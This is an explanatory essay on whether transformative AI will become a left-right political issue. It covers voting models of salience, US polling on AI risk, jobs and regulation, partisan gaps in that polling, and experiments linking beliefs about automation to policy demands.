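# Public opinion, political coalitions and the left-right politics of transformative AI

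## What it would mean for AI to have a political left and right

An issue has a left and a right when people's general politics predicts where they stand on it. This predictability is called left-right alignment, and it comes in degrees. In the United States today, someone who knows only that a voter is a Republican can usually guess the voter's view of abortion correctly. Many Americans also dislike changing their clocks for daylight saving time, but knowing a person's party is little help in predicting whether they hold that view.

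Artificial intelligence (AI) is a new political issue, and politicians have only begun to take sides on it. Governments decide how companies may build AI, who pays when it causes harm and what help goes to people who lose their jobs to it. In a democracy, those decisions depend on parties and elections. If parties divide over AI along left-right lines, the rules may change each time power changes hands. Otherwise, the disputes will take place within parties. Most research on such questions is American and assumes two large parties, so it is a weaker guide to countries where five or six compete.

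### Which AI

Transformative AI is AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Holden Karnofsky set out this definition for the grantmaking organization Open Philanthropy in 2016, in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He wanted a broader term than "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which usually means AI with the full range of human abilities. Because the definition is based on the size of the effect on society, a system could be transformative without resembling a human mind.

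The bar for calling AI "transformative" is very high. Luke Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood how high, perhaps because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller. He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and the change that followed the industrial revolution was far larger than anything around the Black Death, the scientific revolution or the two world wars.

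Smaller changes can still be permanent. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) proposed three levels of change, all practically irreversible. "Narrowly transformative" AI would alter one domain, as nuclear weapons altered war, and they thought AI surveillance might do this without any further technical advance. "Transformative AI" would bring change on the scale of electricity. "Radically transformative AI", the top level, would bring change on the scale of the industrial revolution, as in Karnofsky's definition.

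Pollsters often ask whether AI makes people excited or worried without specifying whether they mean a chatbot that drafts cover letters or machines that could do every job in the country. Two respondents can therefore give the same answer about different things, and someone who likes the chatbot but dreads the machines can give only one answer. Pollsters can ask more specific questions. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, ran an early survey of American attitudes. Dafoe's charts from that survey, in *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, show support for developing AI separately from support for developing "high-level machine intelligence", meaning roughly AI that matches people at most tasks.

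In 2018, the politics of AI was mostly a list of questions. Dafoe (2018), in the research agenda *AI Governance*, asked how public opinion would emerge, whether religions or economic classes would hold distinct views, and whether regulating AI or taxing AI companies would become a campaign theme. Dafoe doubted that the public would just follow its leaders. When the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, the Eisenhower administration tried to persuade Americans that it did not matter much, but public alarm redirected US technology policy within months. Dafoe added that these questions would generally matter less if AGI arrived within ten years, by 2028, presumably because mass politics moves slowly.

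### From opinions to politics

Politicians can safely ignore many opinions, but they find it much harder to ignore a constituency, a group of voters who share a demand and will reward or punish politicians over it. American retirees are a constituency for Social Security, the public pension, and a member of Congress who proposes to cut it can expect to lose votes among them at the next election. Hardly any of the people who hate changing their clocks would vote out a senator over it, so they are not a constituency.

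For the clock-haters, the issue lacks salience, the weight a voter gives it compared with other issues. A voter may have firm views on both whaling and unemployment but choose between candidates on unemployment alone.

Nobody has a worked-out view on every policy, and parties offer a shortcut. A party cue is a signal from a party or its leaders to supporters about which position their side takes. For example, someone who has never thought about a trade agreement might oppose it after hearing their party's presidential candidate call it a disaster. Parties can also have issue ownership, which means the public believes one party handles an issue better than the other. Americans have long tended to believe this of Democrats on health care and Republicans on national security. A party can own an issue even when the two parties' plans are nearly the same.

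Polarization is the process by which supporters of opposed parties move apart on an issue. In the early 1970s, Democratic and Republican voters held much the same mixture of views on abortion, but they separated over the following decades. A country can also be bitterly split over an issue without dividing into left and right. Alvarez and Morrier (2025), in *Do Polarized Issues Carry More Weight in Voter Decision-Making?*, use "policy polarization" for a public that gathers at two extremes, regardless of party, and "partisan polarization" for a public whose views line up with party.

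That can happen with a cross-cutting issue, one that divides people within each party rather than dividing the parties from each other. British membership of the European Union was like this for decades, with committed supporters and opponents in both the Conservative and Labour parties. *Activists and Conflict Extension in American Party Politics* (Layman, Carsey and colleagues, 2010) reviews older research in which party leaders play such an issue down and stay near the center on it, since a fight would split their own side. The weaker party sometimes has a motive to start that fight, because it might break up the majority.

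### The two axes of American politics

Political scientists often place American voters on a map with two axes. The horizontal axis is economic and runs from redistribution on the left to free markets on the right. The vertical axis is social and runs from liberal views on matters such as race, religion and abortion at the top to conservative views at the bottom. The angle of the line that best separates Democrats from Republicans on this map shows which issues divide the parties. A vertical line means that only economic issues do, a horizontal line means that only social issues do, and a slanted line means that both do.

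The political scientist Kyle Saunders, in *AIPolitics 18*, describes the history as a rotation of this line. In 1960 it was nearly vertical. The main conflict was still the New Deal one between labor and capital, and many socially conservative people voted Democratic because of their economic interests. By 1996 the line had rotated clockwise as the religious right organized and cultural issues became part of the conflict. It kept rotating, and Saunders puts it close to horizontal by 2024, with education as the best single predictor of which side a voter is on. Saunders borrows the picture from Jennifer Victor and Scott McClurg and warns that the angles are visual approximations, not estimates from data.

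The line dividing the parties can turn without any voter changing their opinions. A voter might be two points left of center on economics and three points to the conservative side on social questions. If only economics counts, this voter is two points inside Democratic territory. If social questions count equally, the voter is one point inside Republican territory, because the three conservative points outweigh the two left-wing ones.

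The underlying theory comes largely from Gary Miller and Norman Schofield. In *Activists and Partisan Realignment in the United States* (2003), they argued that realignments arise from the interaction of candidates and activists. A candidate takes a position on the neglected axis to win over people who care intensely about it, those people become active in the party, and the party's position shifts with them. In *Critical Elections and Political Realignments in the USA* (2003), Schofield, Miller and Martin applied the two-axis view to the presidential elections from 1964 to 1972, when civil rights became as important a dividing line as economics, and saw a resemblance to the years before the Civil War.

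Democrats and Republicans have polarized on economic, racial and cultural issues at once, a pattern Layman and colleagues call conflict extension. Miller and Schofield had expected the parties to grow closer on economics as they moved apart on social questions. Using surveys of delegates to the national party conventions from 1972 to 2004, Layman and colleagues trace much of the pattern to the way parties choose candidates. After the reforms of the 1970s opened up presidential nominations, ambitious candidates could recruit new groups of activists, as Ronald Reagan's supporters did with evangelical Christians before 1980. Existing activists who were strongly committed to the party then brought their own views into line. Bafumi and Shapiro, in *A New Partisan Voter*, describe a similar result among ordinary voters, whose partisanship is still based on economic issues but now also on social,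 racial and religious ones.

The tilt of the line shows only the relative weight of the economic and cultural arguments. The line can therefore flatten even when the parties fight harder over taxes than they did in 1960, if they fight harder still over culture. A new issue such as AI could likewise join the existing bundle without displacing any other issue. *The Political Dynamics of Partisan Polarization* (Schmidt, Carmines and Sniderman, 2025) found that the Americans who polarized did so across whole policy domains rather than one issue at a time.

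Scholars also disagree about whether party leaders or voters changed what divides the parties. In the standard account, by Edward Carmines and James Stimson, party leaders took positions on race after 1964 and voters followed. Saunders, who has argued the other side with Alan Abramowitz since the 1990s, thinks voters played at least as large a part, because once the parties had made their differences plain, people moved to the one that already matched their views. In the first account, AI's place in party politics would depend mostly on party leaders, while in the second it would depend more on what voters already believe about technology, jobs and regulation. Saunders's map for 2026 shows AI as a separate division within both parties, though only among politicians, donors and policy people.

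### How much an issue pulls on a vote

A simple model helps to show when opinions about AI would change votes. Suppose a scale of AI regulation from 0 (none) to 10 (the strictest imaginable), and place the voter and both parties on it. Then:

pull toward party B = salience × (distance from voter to party A − distance from voter to party B)

In an example with invented numbers, a voter at 8 wants strict rules, and AI has a salience of 0.05, which makes it a minor consideration.

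| Party A | Party B | Voter's distance from A | Voter's distance from B | Pull toward B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0.30 |

The voter's position and the salience of the issue are the same in every row. Only the parties' positions change, and the pull rises from 0 to 0.30. Strong opinions move few votes when the parties differ little, and they give neither party an advantage when both hold the same position. With the parties at 5 and 6, salience would have to rise sixfold, from 0.05 to 0.30, to match the pull from parties at 2 and 8.

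Even a pull of 0.30 from AI may not decide a vote, because other issues also have a pull. If the same voter gives the cost of living a salience of 0.40 and finds party A one point closer on that issue, the pull toward A is 0.40, and A wins the vote despite its position on AI.

The model omits party loyalty and issue ownership, so it cannot represent a voter who sees two parties with identical AI policies but trusts one more to carry them out. It also assumes that voters know where the parties stand. An issue that strongly influences individual votes may still not help either party. If half the electorate is at 8 and half at 2, parties at 8 and 2 attract equal numbers of voters, and the result does not change.

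Salience is the hard part to measure. Asking people which issues matter most to them works poorly. According to Hanretty, Lauderdale and Vivyan (2020), in *A Choice-Based Measure of Issue Importance in the Electorate*, people often name issues they have heard a lot about, and their answers do little to explain how they vote. Hanretty and colleagues instead inferred an issue's importance from the choices people made. British respondents gave their own positions on seven issues, drawn from a bank of 34, and then chose between pairs of fictional candidates with random positions on three of those seven. An issue is important in this sense if disagreement on it reliably makes people less likely to choose a candidate, whether or not they would have named it. Hanretty and colleagues use "importance" for the weight a voter gives an issue and "salience" for visible differences between the parties,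 so "salience" can mean different things in different studies.

Alvarez and Morrier ran a simpler version with 2,109 registered US voters just after the 2022 midterm elections. Respondents said whether they agreed with 19 proposals and then chose between candidates who each took a stand on two of them. Issues weighed more in these choices when voters' views on them lined up with party, but not when the public was merely divided. This complicates the model, which treats salience and the distance between the parties as separate quantities, because in practice the two may well rise together. If they do, an issue that turns partisan gains influence through both. But the finding is a correlation, and people may instead change parties over the issues they already care about most.

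The British evidence contains a clear exception to this link. Britain has not used the death penalty since the 1960s, and its parties rarely discuss it. Yet Hanretty and colleagues found that large groups of voters on opposite sides of the issue gave it considerable weight when choosing between the fictional candidates. They concluded that it would become highly contentious if national politicians took it up.

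## What the public thinks about AI and how much it matters to them

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organization NORC at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 US adults on September 24–28, 2026. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly, and about a quarter at about the right pace (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers.

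Many Americans also worry that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, 38% of adults were very concerned about this and 35% were somewhat concerned. The Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı (2026) reported a sample of 1,202 people.

These numbers are weak evidence of how anyone will vote. Polls on AI measure people's general mood about it, their fear of specific harms, their support for particular policies, and the priority they give it among other issues. A nurse might dislike AI in general, doubt that it will kill anyone, support safety tests for new models, and vote based only on the cost of rent.

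### General mood

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys for the research website Our World in Data and found that more people were negative about AI than positive in all five. The surveys took place between March and October 2026, with samples of 1,320 to 3,488 adults. Roser left out polls of "opt-in" panels, which anyone can join, because their results can be badly wrong. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3% when Pew Research Center asked a panel it had recruited at random.

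How much negative views of AI outnumber positive ones depends heavily on whether people can choose a middle answer. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% were equally both. Quinnipiac offered no middle answer in March, and 55% expected AI to do more harm than good while 34% expected more good. The negative share is nearly the same in both polls, but negative answers outnumber positive ones by almost six to one in Pew's and by less than two to one in Quinnipiac's. Many people who would choose a middle answer seem to lean positive when they don't have one, although the two questions differ too much to be sure.

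Other polls fit this pattern. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (2026), a majority of Americans called AI's effect on society mixed, while 35% called it negative and 10% positive. In an NBC News poll of registered voters, 57% said AI's risks were greater than its benefits, and 34% said the benefits were greater. Smith (2026), in *Poll*, noted that only the Democratic Party and Iran were less popular than AI among the topics in that survey.

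Pew has asked its question every year since 2021. The "more concerned" share rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has since stayed between 50% and 52%, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026). The jump followed the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, which gave many people their first experience of a capable chatbot.

The public has become more familiar with AI without growing fonder of it. When Zhang and Dafoe published their survey in 2019, AI was still an abstraction to most respondents. In 2021, Pew still began its question by explaining that AI programs learn tasks humans typically do, according to Roser. By early 2026, roughly one in four adults used chatbots every day, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026).

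The national average has held steady since 2023, but opinion within the parties has changed. The table gives the share of each group that was more concerned than excited about AI, from Roser and from Anderson and Bishop (2025), *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*.

| Year | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 52% | 46% | 59% |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% | 50% |
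| 2026 | 52% | 56% | 49% |

Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats by 13 points in 2023, but by 2026 Democrats were more worried by 7 points. Worry had risen among Democrats and fallen among Republicans, and the two changes almost cancelled out in the national figure.

### Fear of specific harms

Quinnipiac's 73% comes from a question about how concerned people were that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". Someone who thinks the chance is one in a hundred can reasonably be very concerned about it, so the figure should not be read as the share of people who expect extinction. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters conducted for the politics magazine *The Argument* between May 29 and June 3, 2026, 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). That is still a large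 share, but it is little more than a third of Quinnipiac's figure.

When Quinnipiac asked respondents which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so.

Fear for jobs is more common than fear of extinction. Nearly eight in ten adults expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next decade, according to a Gallup and Bentley University poll reported by Semafor. But people tend to think AI will be worse for others than for themselves. Pew Research Center's *Americans predict AI’s impact on society, them will be more negative* (2026) found that 40% expect AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, while 31% expect a negative effect on themselves. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found the same difference across many earlier surveys.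 In 2023, 53% of US adults expected AI to increase unemployment, but in early 2025 only 31% of workers were fairly or very worried that their own type of work could be automated in their lifetime, up from 23% in 2021.

### Support for regulation

Support for regulating AI looks almost unanimous in some polls. In Quinnipiac University Poll's September survey, 91% said it was very or somewhat important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI. But "guardrails" can mean anything from a warning label to a ban, and respondents didn't have to consider what they would give up for them. AP-NORC's list of priorities has a similar weakness, since respondents could call every item extremely important. Most adults gave high priority to both growing the economy and minimizing environmental harm, without saying which they would choose if a new data center helped the economy but harmed the environment,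 or the reverse.

Some pollsters do mention that regulation could slow AI development. When Quinnipiac asked about making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", 86% were in favor and 9% against. Gallup, working with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with American technological competitiveness, asked respondents to choose between rules and speed. Eighty percent wanted the government to maintain rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, 9% preferred speed even with fewer rules, and 11% were unsure.

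Slower development is not much of a sacrifice for someone who already thinks AI is developing too fast, so these results don't prove that support survives a trade-off, although they are often read that way. A harder test would involve something most people want, such as cheaper medicine, higher growth or staying ahead of China. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, tested the last of these by having respondents consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. The share who preferred policies for developing AI as quickly as possible then rose by 14 points to 33%, which is a large shift from one argument, although two-thirds still did not choose speed.

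Pollsters can also present both sides of an issue before asking for an opinion. The University of Maryland did this for a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Respondents read arguments for and against a ban, including that it could give an advantage to enemies who used such weapons anyway. Afterward, 74% favored the treaty, down from 81% in 2024. At least on this subject, support was high even among people who had read the counterarguments.

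Some poll questions are worded in a way that invites agreement. In a 2025 Axios Harris poll, 77% of adults wanted companies to "take AI creation slowly and get it right the first time", according to AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025). This wording combines a debatable policy (going slowly) with a goal nobody opposes (getting it right), so people who want companies to go quickly and get it right have no good answer. Polls that ask only about speed get lower but very consistent results. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), based on a February survey, 63% said "too quickly", 19% "about the right pace", 2% "too slowly" and 16% "not sure". AP-NORC found almost the same share saying "too fast", 64%, but hardly anyone was undecided and more people chose "about right" or "too slow".

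Question wording can turn a clear majority into a near-consensus, but none of these wordings produced a majority for going faster or for fewer rules.

### Polls from advocacy groups

Groups that campaign on AI also commission polls, and the most dramatic numbers often come from their press releases. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, found that just under two-thirds of adults favored an immediate pause on developing advanced AI until it is proven safe. Quinnipiac gave respondents four options for what AI companies should do. Only 30% chose a very similar policy, which was to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and another 47% chose slowing down.

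The two polls were about a year apart, but Quinnipiac's version was if anything easier to support, since evaluating a system's safety is less demanding than proving it. The format more likely explains the difference. People who are asked only about a pause can support it to express general worry, but many of them prefer slowing down when that is also an option. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

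Quinnipiac's poll supports the Future of Life Institute's result on the milder policy. Nearly three-quarters of the institute's respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development, and 77% of Quinnipiac's chose either slowing or stopping. Advocates' polls sometimes find even less support for regulation than independent ones. According to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, the AI Policy Institute, a Washington group that favors tighter rules, found 68% support for a formal government review of the most advanced models before wide release. Quinnipiac found 86% support for independent safety standards, perhaps because a government review is more specific and more intrusive.

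Poll results differ more on trust in AI companies, but in both polls below most people did not trust them. In a December 2025 poll for the progressive campaign group Demand Progress, 8% of Democrats, 9% of independents and 18% of Republicans trusted companies to "adequately prioritize safety", according to Common Dreams. In Quinnipiac's poll, 24% of adults had at least some trust in the leaders of AI companies.

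Advocacy groups gain an advantage in polling mainly by choosing what to ask. They ask about their own priority, such as pausing AI or beating China, and can publish an accurate percentage while leaving out the question that would have complicated it.

### Where Democrats and Republicans differ

In an August 2023 poll of 1,001 registered voters, similar shares of Democrats (75%) and Republicans (78%) thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, according to The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI*. Since then, concern has grown among liberals but not conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

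Democrats are also more likely than Republicans to call AI's risks in general very serious, by 53% to 29% in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The partisan gap on the pace of AI varies between polls. In a poll of May 29–June 1, YouGov (2026) found that Democrats were only five points more likely than Republicans to say AI was advancing too quickly. Four months later, AP-NORC found a 22-point gap.

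| Question | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI risks are very serious | YouGov, September 2026 | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, September 2026, from Labow | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Government should review advanced models before release | AI Policy Institute, 2026, from Fort Worth Star-Telegram | 76% | 64% | 12 |
| Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | Gallup | 88% | 79% | 9 |
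| More concerned than excited | Pew, June 2026, from Roser | 56% | 49% | 7 |
| AI is advancing too quickly | YouGov, May–June 2026 | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| Ban lethal autonomous weapons by treaty | University of Maryland | 77% | 75% | 2 |

The smallest gaps between the parties may be noise. AP-NORC's margin of error is 2.9 points for the whole sample, but it is larger for each party, which has fewer respondents. If about 850 of the 2,140 respondents belonged to each party, each party's margin would be 2.9 × √(2,140/850), or about 4.6 points. The margin on the difference between the parties would be √2 times that, or about 6.5 points. A gap of 2 or 5 points could therefore easily be due to chance, but a gap of 22 points is unlikely to be.

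The two widest gaps come from September 2026, so timing may explain part of the pattern. By then, Ortutay and Sanders report, leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown and President Trump was arguing against one. This gave Republicans a cue they may not have had in May. Comparing the polls provides only weak evidence of a timing effect, because AP-NORC recruits its panel at random and YouGov's members sign themselves up.

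Timing can't fully explain the gaps between the parties, because the gaps also vary from question to question within AP-NORC's poll, where the same people answered in the same week. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans gave high priority to human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation. Democrats were more likely to stress environmental harm, while Republicans were more likely to stress economic growth and competition with countries such as China. The parties disagreed about those issues long before AI, so people are presumably answering partly from views they already held.

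Confidence in regulators also differs by party, apparently because it depends on who is in office. In March 2025, two months into Trump's second term, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, according to Anderson and Bishop. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) describes this gap as a reversal of the earlier pattern. Democrats were more likely to trust the European Union (54%) than their own country. Many Democrats therefore want strict rules but do not expect their government to enforce them well.

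### A shared opinion or a constituency

Worry about AI was very common before the 2026 midterms, but there is little sign that it had produced a national constituency, whose members would rank AI above most other issues, belong to organizations that could mobilize them, and in some cases change their vote over it.

In *The Argument*'s poll, just 6% of registered voters listed AI among their top two issues. The 27% who thought AI was likely to cause human extinction were barely more likely than other voters to list it. A quarter of all registered voters held that belief but did not put AI in their top two. With rounding, that leaves about 2% who held the belief and listed AI, or roughly 7% of those who expected extinction, compared with between 5% and 6% of everyone else.

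Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical for people until they see effects in their own lives. Some respondents may also have ticked "likely" without believing it very firmly, as people do in surveys. Others may think they can do nothing. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told Ortutay and Sanders about the fear of losing work to self-driving trucks and said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

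Theusch also shows why 6% may be too low. A driver who fears automation might well answer "jobs" when a pollster asks for the most important issue, and someone angry about a data center might answer "electricity bills". Hanretty and colleagues also found that lists of top issues are a poor guide to voting. But AI was constantly in the news in June, which may have pushed the figure up. The 6% also predates the warnings about rogue AI agents that came before Quinnipiac's September poll. Those warnings did little to change the general mood, though. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good was 55% in March and 53% in September.

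Polls provide only limited evidence of whether people are organizing around AI. The Future of Life Institute, the AI Policy Institute and Demand Progress all claim public support for their proposals, and their surveys show that the support exists. But agreeing with a proposal in a survey doesn't mean that a respondent has joined a group, and it gives a senator no reason to expect a call from that person. Membership, donations and meeting attendance would be better evidence, particularly among people who were not activists before.

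It is even harder to tell from questions about pace, danger or rules whether people would switch votes over AI. A good test would include AI in candidate-choice experiments like those of Hanretty and colleagues or Alvarez and Morrier. Even a small group could matter if its members were ready to switch. Out of 1,000 voters, 60 would put AI in their top two issues. Suppose that 15 of them, an invented figure, would switch parties over it, 10 from party A to party B and 5 from B to A. Party B would gain a net five votes and party A would lose five, changing the margin by ten votes, or one percentage point. That would decide a Senate race only if it were close.

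Public opinion can gain electoral force quickly, as Jain illustrates with abortion. Ending *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 ruling that protected abortion rights nationally, was already unpopular, but polls gave little warning of how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned *Roe* in 2022. However, the parties had taken opposite sides on abortion for decades, so voters angry about the decision knew whom to punish. About four in ten Americans trust neither party on AI, so if AI suddenly frightened the public, many of them would have no obvious way to vote on the issue.

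## How expected winners and losers shape what voters want

People who trust neither party on AI may still have a clear idea of who will gain and lose from it, and that could eventually decide how they vote. A paralegal who believes AI will replace paralegals might want a tax on automation and then vote for a candidate who promises one. But either step can fail. There is good evidence on what people believe about AI and jobs, mixed evidence that these beliefs create policy demands, and very little evidence that the demands change votes.

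### What people believe about AI and work

Pessimism about jobs extends beyond the United States. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. In the comparison group, 66% expected AI to reduce employment and 24% expected an increase. Few of them knew much about the technology. Given three descriptions of how chatbots work, only 24% chose the correct one, prediction, which is fewer than random guessing would produce.

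Most people are judging AI by what they expect it to do rather than by what they have experienced. A sociologist who surveyed 1,250 US workers in the summer of 2026 found little direct effect of AI on their jobs so far, according to Fortune (2026). But in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that June, reported by Konduparty, 53% of Americans worried that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work. These expectations could change once people see more of AI's effects.

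Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and colleagues studied these expectations in *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, since published in *Public Opinion Quarterly*. In November 2023, they asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians whether AI would complement or replace workers, raise or lower wages, and lead companies to hire more or fewer people. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, reports that the survey also covered consumer prices and product quality, so respondents could say that AI would both make goods cheaper and put people out of work.

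Borwein and colleagues used latent class analysis to find common combinations of answers. This statistical method assumes that the public contains a few hidden groups, each with its own typical answers. The researchers estimate the size of each group, how its members tend to answer, and the probability that a given person belongs to it.

Suppose 500 of 1,000 people are pessimists, of whom 90% say AI replaces workers and 80% say it lowers wages. The other 500 are optimists, of whom 20% give each of those answers. If the two answers are independent within each group, 500 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 360 pessimists and 500 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 20 optimists give both. Someone who gives both answers is therefore about 95% likely to be a pessimist (360/380). Someone who says AI replaces workers but doesn't lower wages is much harder to classify, since 90 pessimists and 80 optimists would answer that way.

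*Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro, 2026) identifies four groups among survey respondents. Complementers see AI as a tool that makes workers more capable, while Substituters see it as a replacement for them. Skeptics doubt that AI will have the promised effects, and Uncertains don't know what to expect. The distinction between Skeptics and Uncertains is unclear, and the Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans' Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace* describes Skeptics as people without decisive views. Borwein and colleagues say that "a significant portion of the public" sees AI as a threat that would harm consumers and replace workers' skills.

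These groups reflect one point in time, a year after ChatGPT's release. Magistro now plans to survey 2,000 people in each of four waves over 18 months, which should show whether the groups grow or shrink as AI spreads through workplaces.

### From a belief to a policy demand

In Borwein and colleagues' survey, people who saw AI as a threat favored policies that delay job losses over policies that help workers adapt. According to Magistro, substituters were more likely to support automation taxes, heavy regulation of AI and immigration restrictions, while complementers supported retraining and wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a worse-paid one.

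These preferences make sense given what each group expects. Retraining is useful if there will be other jobs to train for. Someone who thinks machines will take those jobs too has more reason to protect the job they already have.

Politicians may not share their voters' expectations. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compares 1,100 local Canadian politicians with 5,510 of their constituents. The politicians most often thought that technology complemented workers, and they favored long-term policies. Citizens were more likely to expect technology to replace workers and to want protection from short-term harm. Politicians were more skeptical in places with heavy exposure to earlier automation, perhaps because they had already seen what it did to local jobs.

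All of these results are correlations, so the surveys do not show that "causal beliefs" (beliefs about what AI causes) themselves cause policy preferences. A voter who dislikes big companies might want to regulate AI for that reason and then readily believe that it harms workers. Researchers can test whether beliefs affect preferences by giving randomly chosen people information about automation and then asking what policies they want.

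In three experiments, Baobao Zhang found that telling people about the threat from automation did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it (Berkman Klein Center, 2019). The information did change what participants believed about the risk, according to the review of this research in *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024).

Other experiments did change policy demands, though mostly toward restraining technology. *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (Gallego, Kuo and colleagues, 2022) found that people in Spain who worried about technology wanted governments to slow it down, but found little evidence that they wanted more compensation, such as unemployment benefits. Battiston and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Anelli and others showed workers videos of AI doing the main task of their occupation. The videos affected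 support for automation taxes and AI regulation but not for ordinary redistribution.

In an experiment by Battiston and colleagues, people read a fictitious politician's statement about automation and AI, while a comparison group read nothing. In the comparison group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. A pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6 points. But all three versions of the statement, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for redistributive policies such as a minimum wage or a universal income. Fear can't easily explain why the optimistic statement had this effect. Perhaps thinking about large economic changes for a few minutes leads people to wonder how to share the gains.

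An average effect can also hide opposite changes in different people's views. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave Americans and Germans scientific information about the likely effects of automation. The information reduced their worries and shifted their policy demands in opposite directions, depending on what they had believed beforehand. A result like Zhang's could therefore mean that nobody changed their mind or that the changes cancelled out.

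By contrast, most of the observational studies Haslberger and colleagues reviewed, which compared workers without trying to change their views, found more support for redistribution or unemployment benefits among workers at greater risk from technology. Those workers may have wanted redistribution anyway because they earn less. Or reading a few paragraphs in a survey may not have the same effect as worrying about a job for years. The experiments are better evidence of cause and effect, but they test a much weaker version of the threat.

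### When people used ChatGPT themselves

To study something closer to real experience, Haslberger and colleagues recruited 1,041 working-age adults in the United Kingdom in July 2023. All had ChatGPT accounts, though most used them rarely or never. Everyone did three office tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging the persuasiveness of two opposing texts and answering questions about a difficult passage. The researchers randomly encouraged 504 participants to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to, then asked everyone about their jobs, AI and government policy.

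People who used ChatGPT were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as beneficial, and 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or want the government to limit it. Using it did not make them more afraid of losing their jobs, but they became more supportive of government-provided training and placed themselves further to the left. The evidence that they wanted the government to guarantee jobs and support the unemployed was weaker.

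These results are a problem for the usual theory that people support welfare policies because they fear needing them. Haslberger and colleagues argue that the participants were thinking of others instead. In their view, people who found ChatGPT useful expected to do well themselves but realized that other workers might not. The Complementers in the North American survey similarly combined optimism about AI with support for retraining.

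The explanation is plausible but untested. Haslberger and colleagues had predicted that using AI would increase fear and produce more negative views of it, and they did not register their alternative theory before the experiment. Question order may also partly explain the apparent move to the left. Participants rated their politics just after answering questions about social policy, so someone who had endorsed several left-wing policies may have felt obliged to call themselves left-wing. The sample also overrepresented men, who accounted for the whole increase in support for training.

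The people in the experiment also had only a brief and fairly pleasant experience with AI, completing three tasks with help from a 2023 chatbot. That is very different from hearing that an employer will no longer pay anyone to do those tasks.

### From a policy demand to a vote

People often say they will act on an opinion and then don't. When Battiston and colleagues offered participants real petitions on Change.org, almost 43% said they intended to sign one, but only about 3% did. Reading an optimistic or balanced statement about AI reduced participants' willingness to sign by about three percentage points.

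Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain why politicians have hesitated to campaign on AI. Borwein and colleagues, by contrast, argue from their own survey that politicians could easily exploit existing divisions because beliefs about AI already line up with party. The two findings are compatible, since people can disagree along party lines and still be hard to mobilize. The petition experiment also used fictitious statements, whereas a real party leader would add a party cue and could repeat the message for months.

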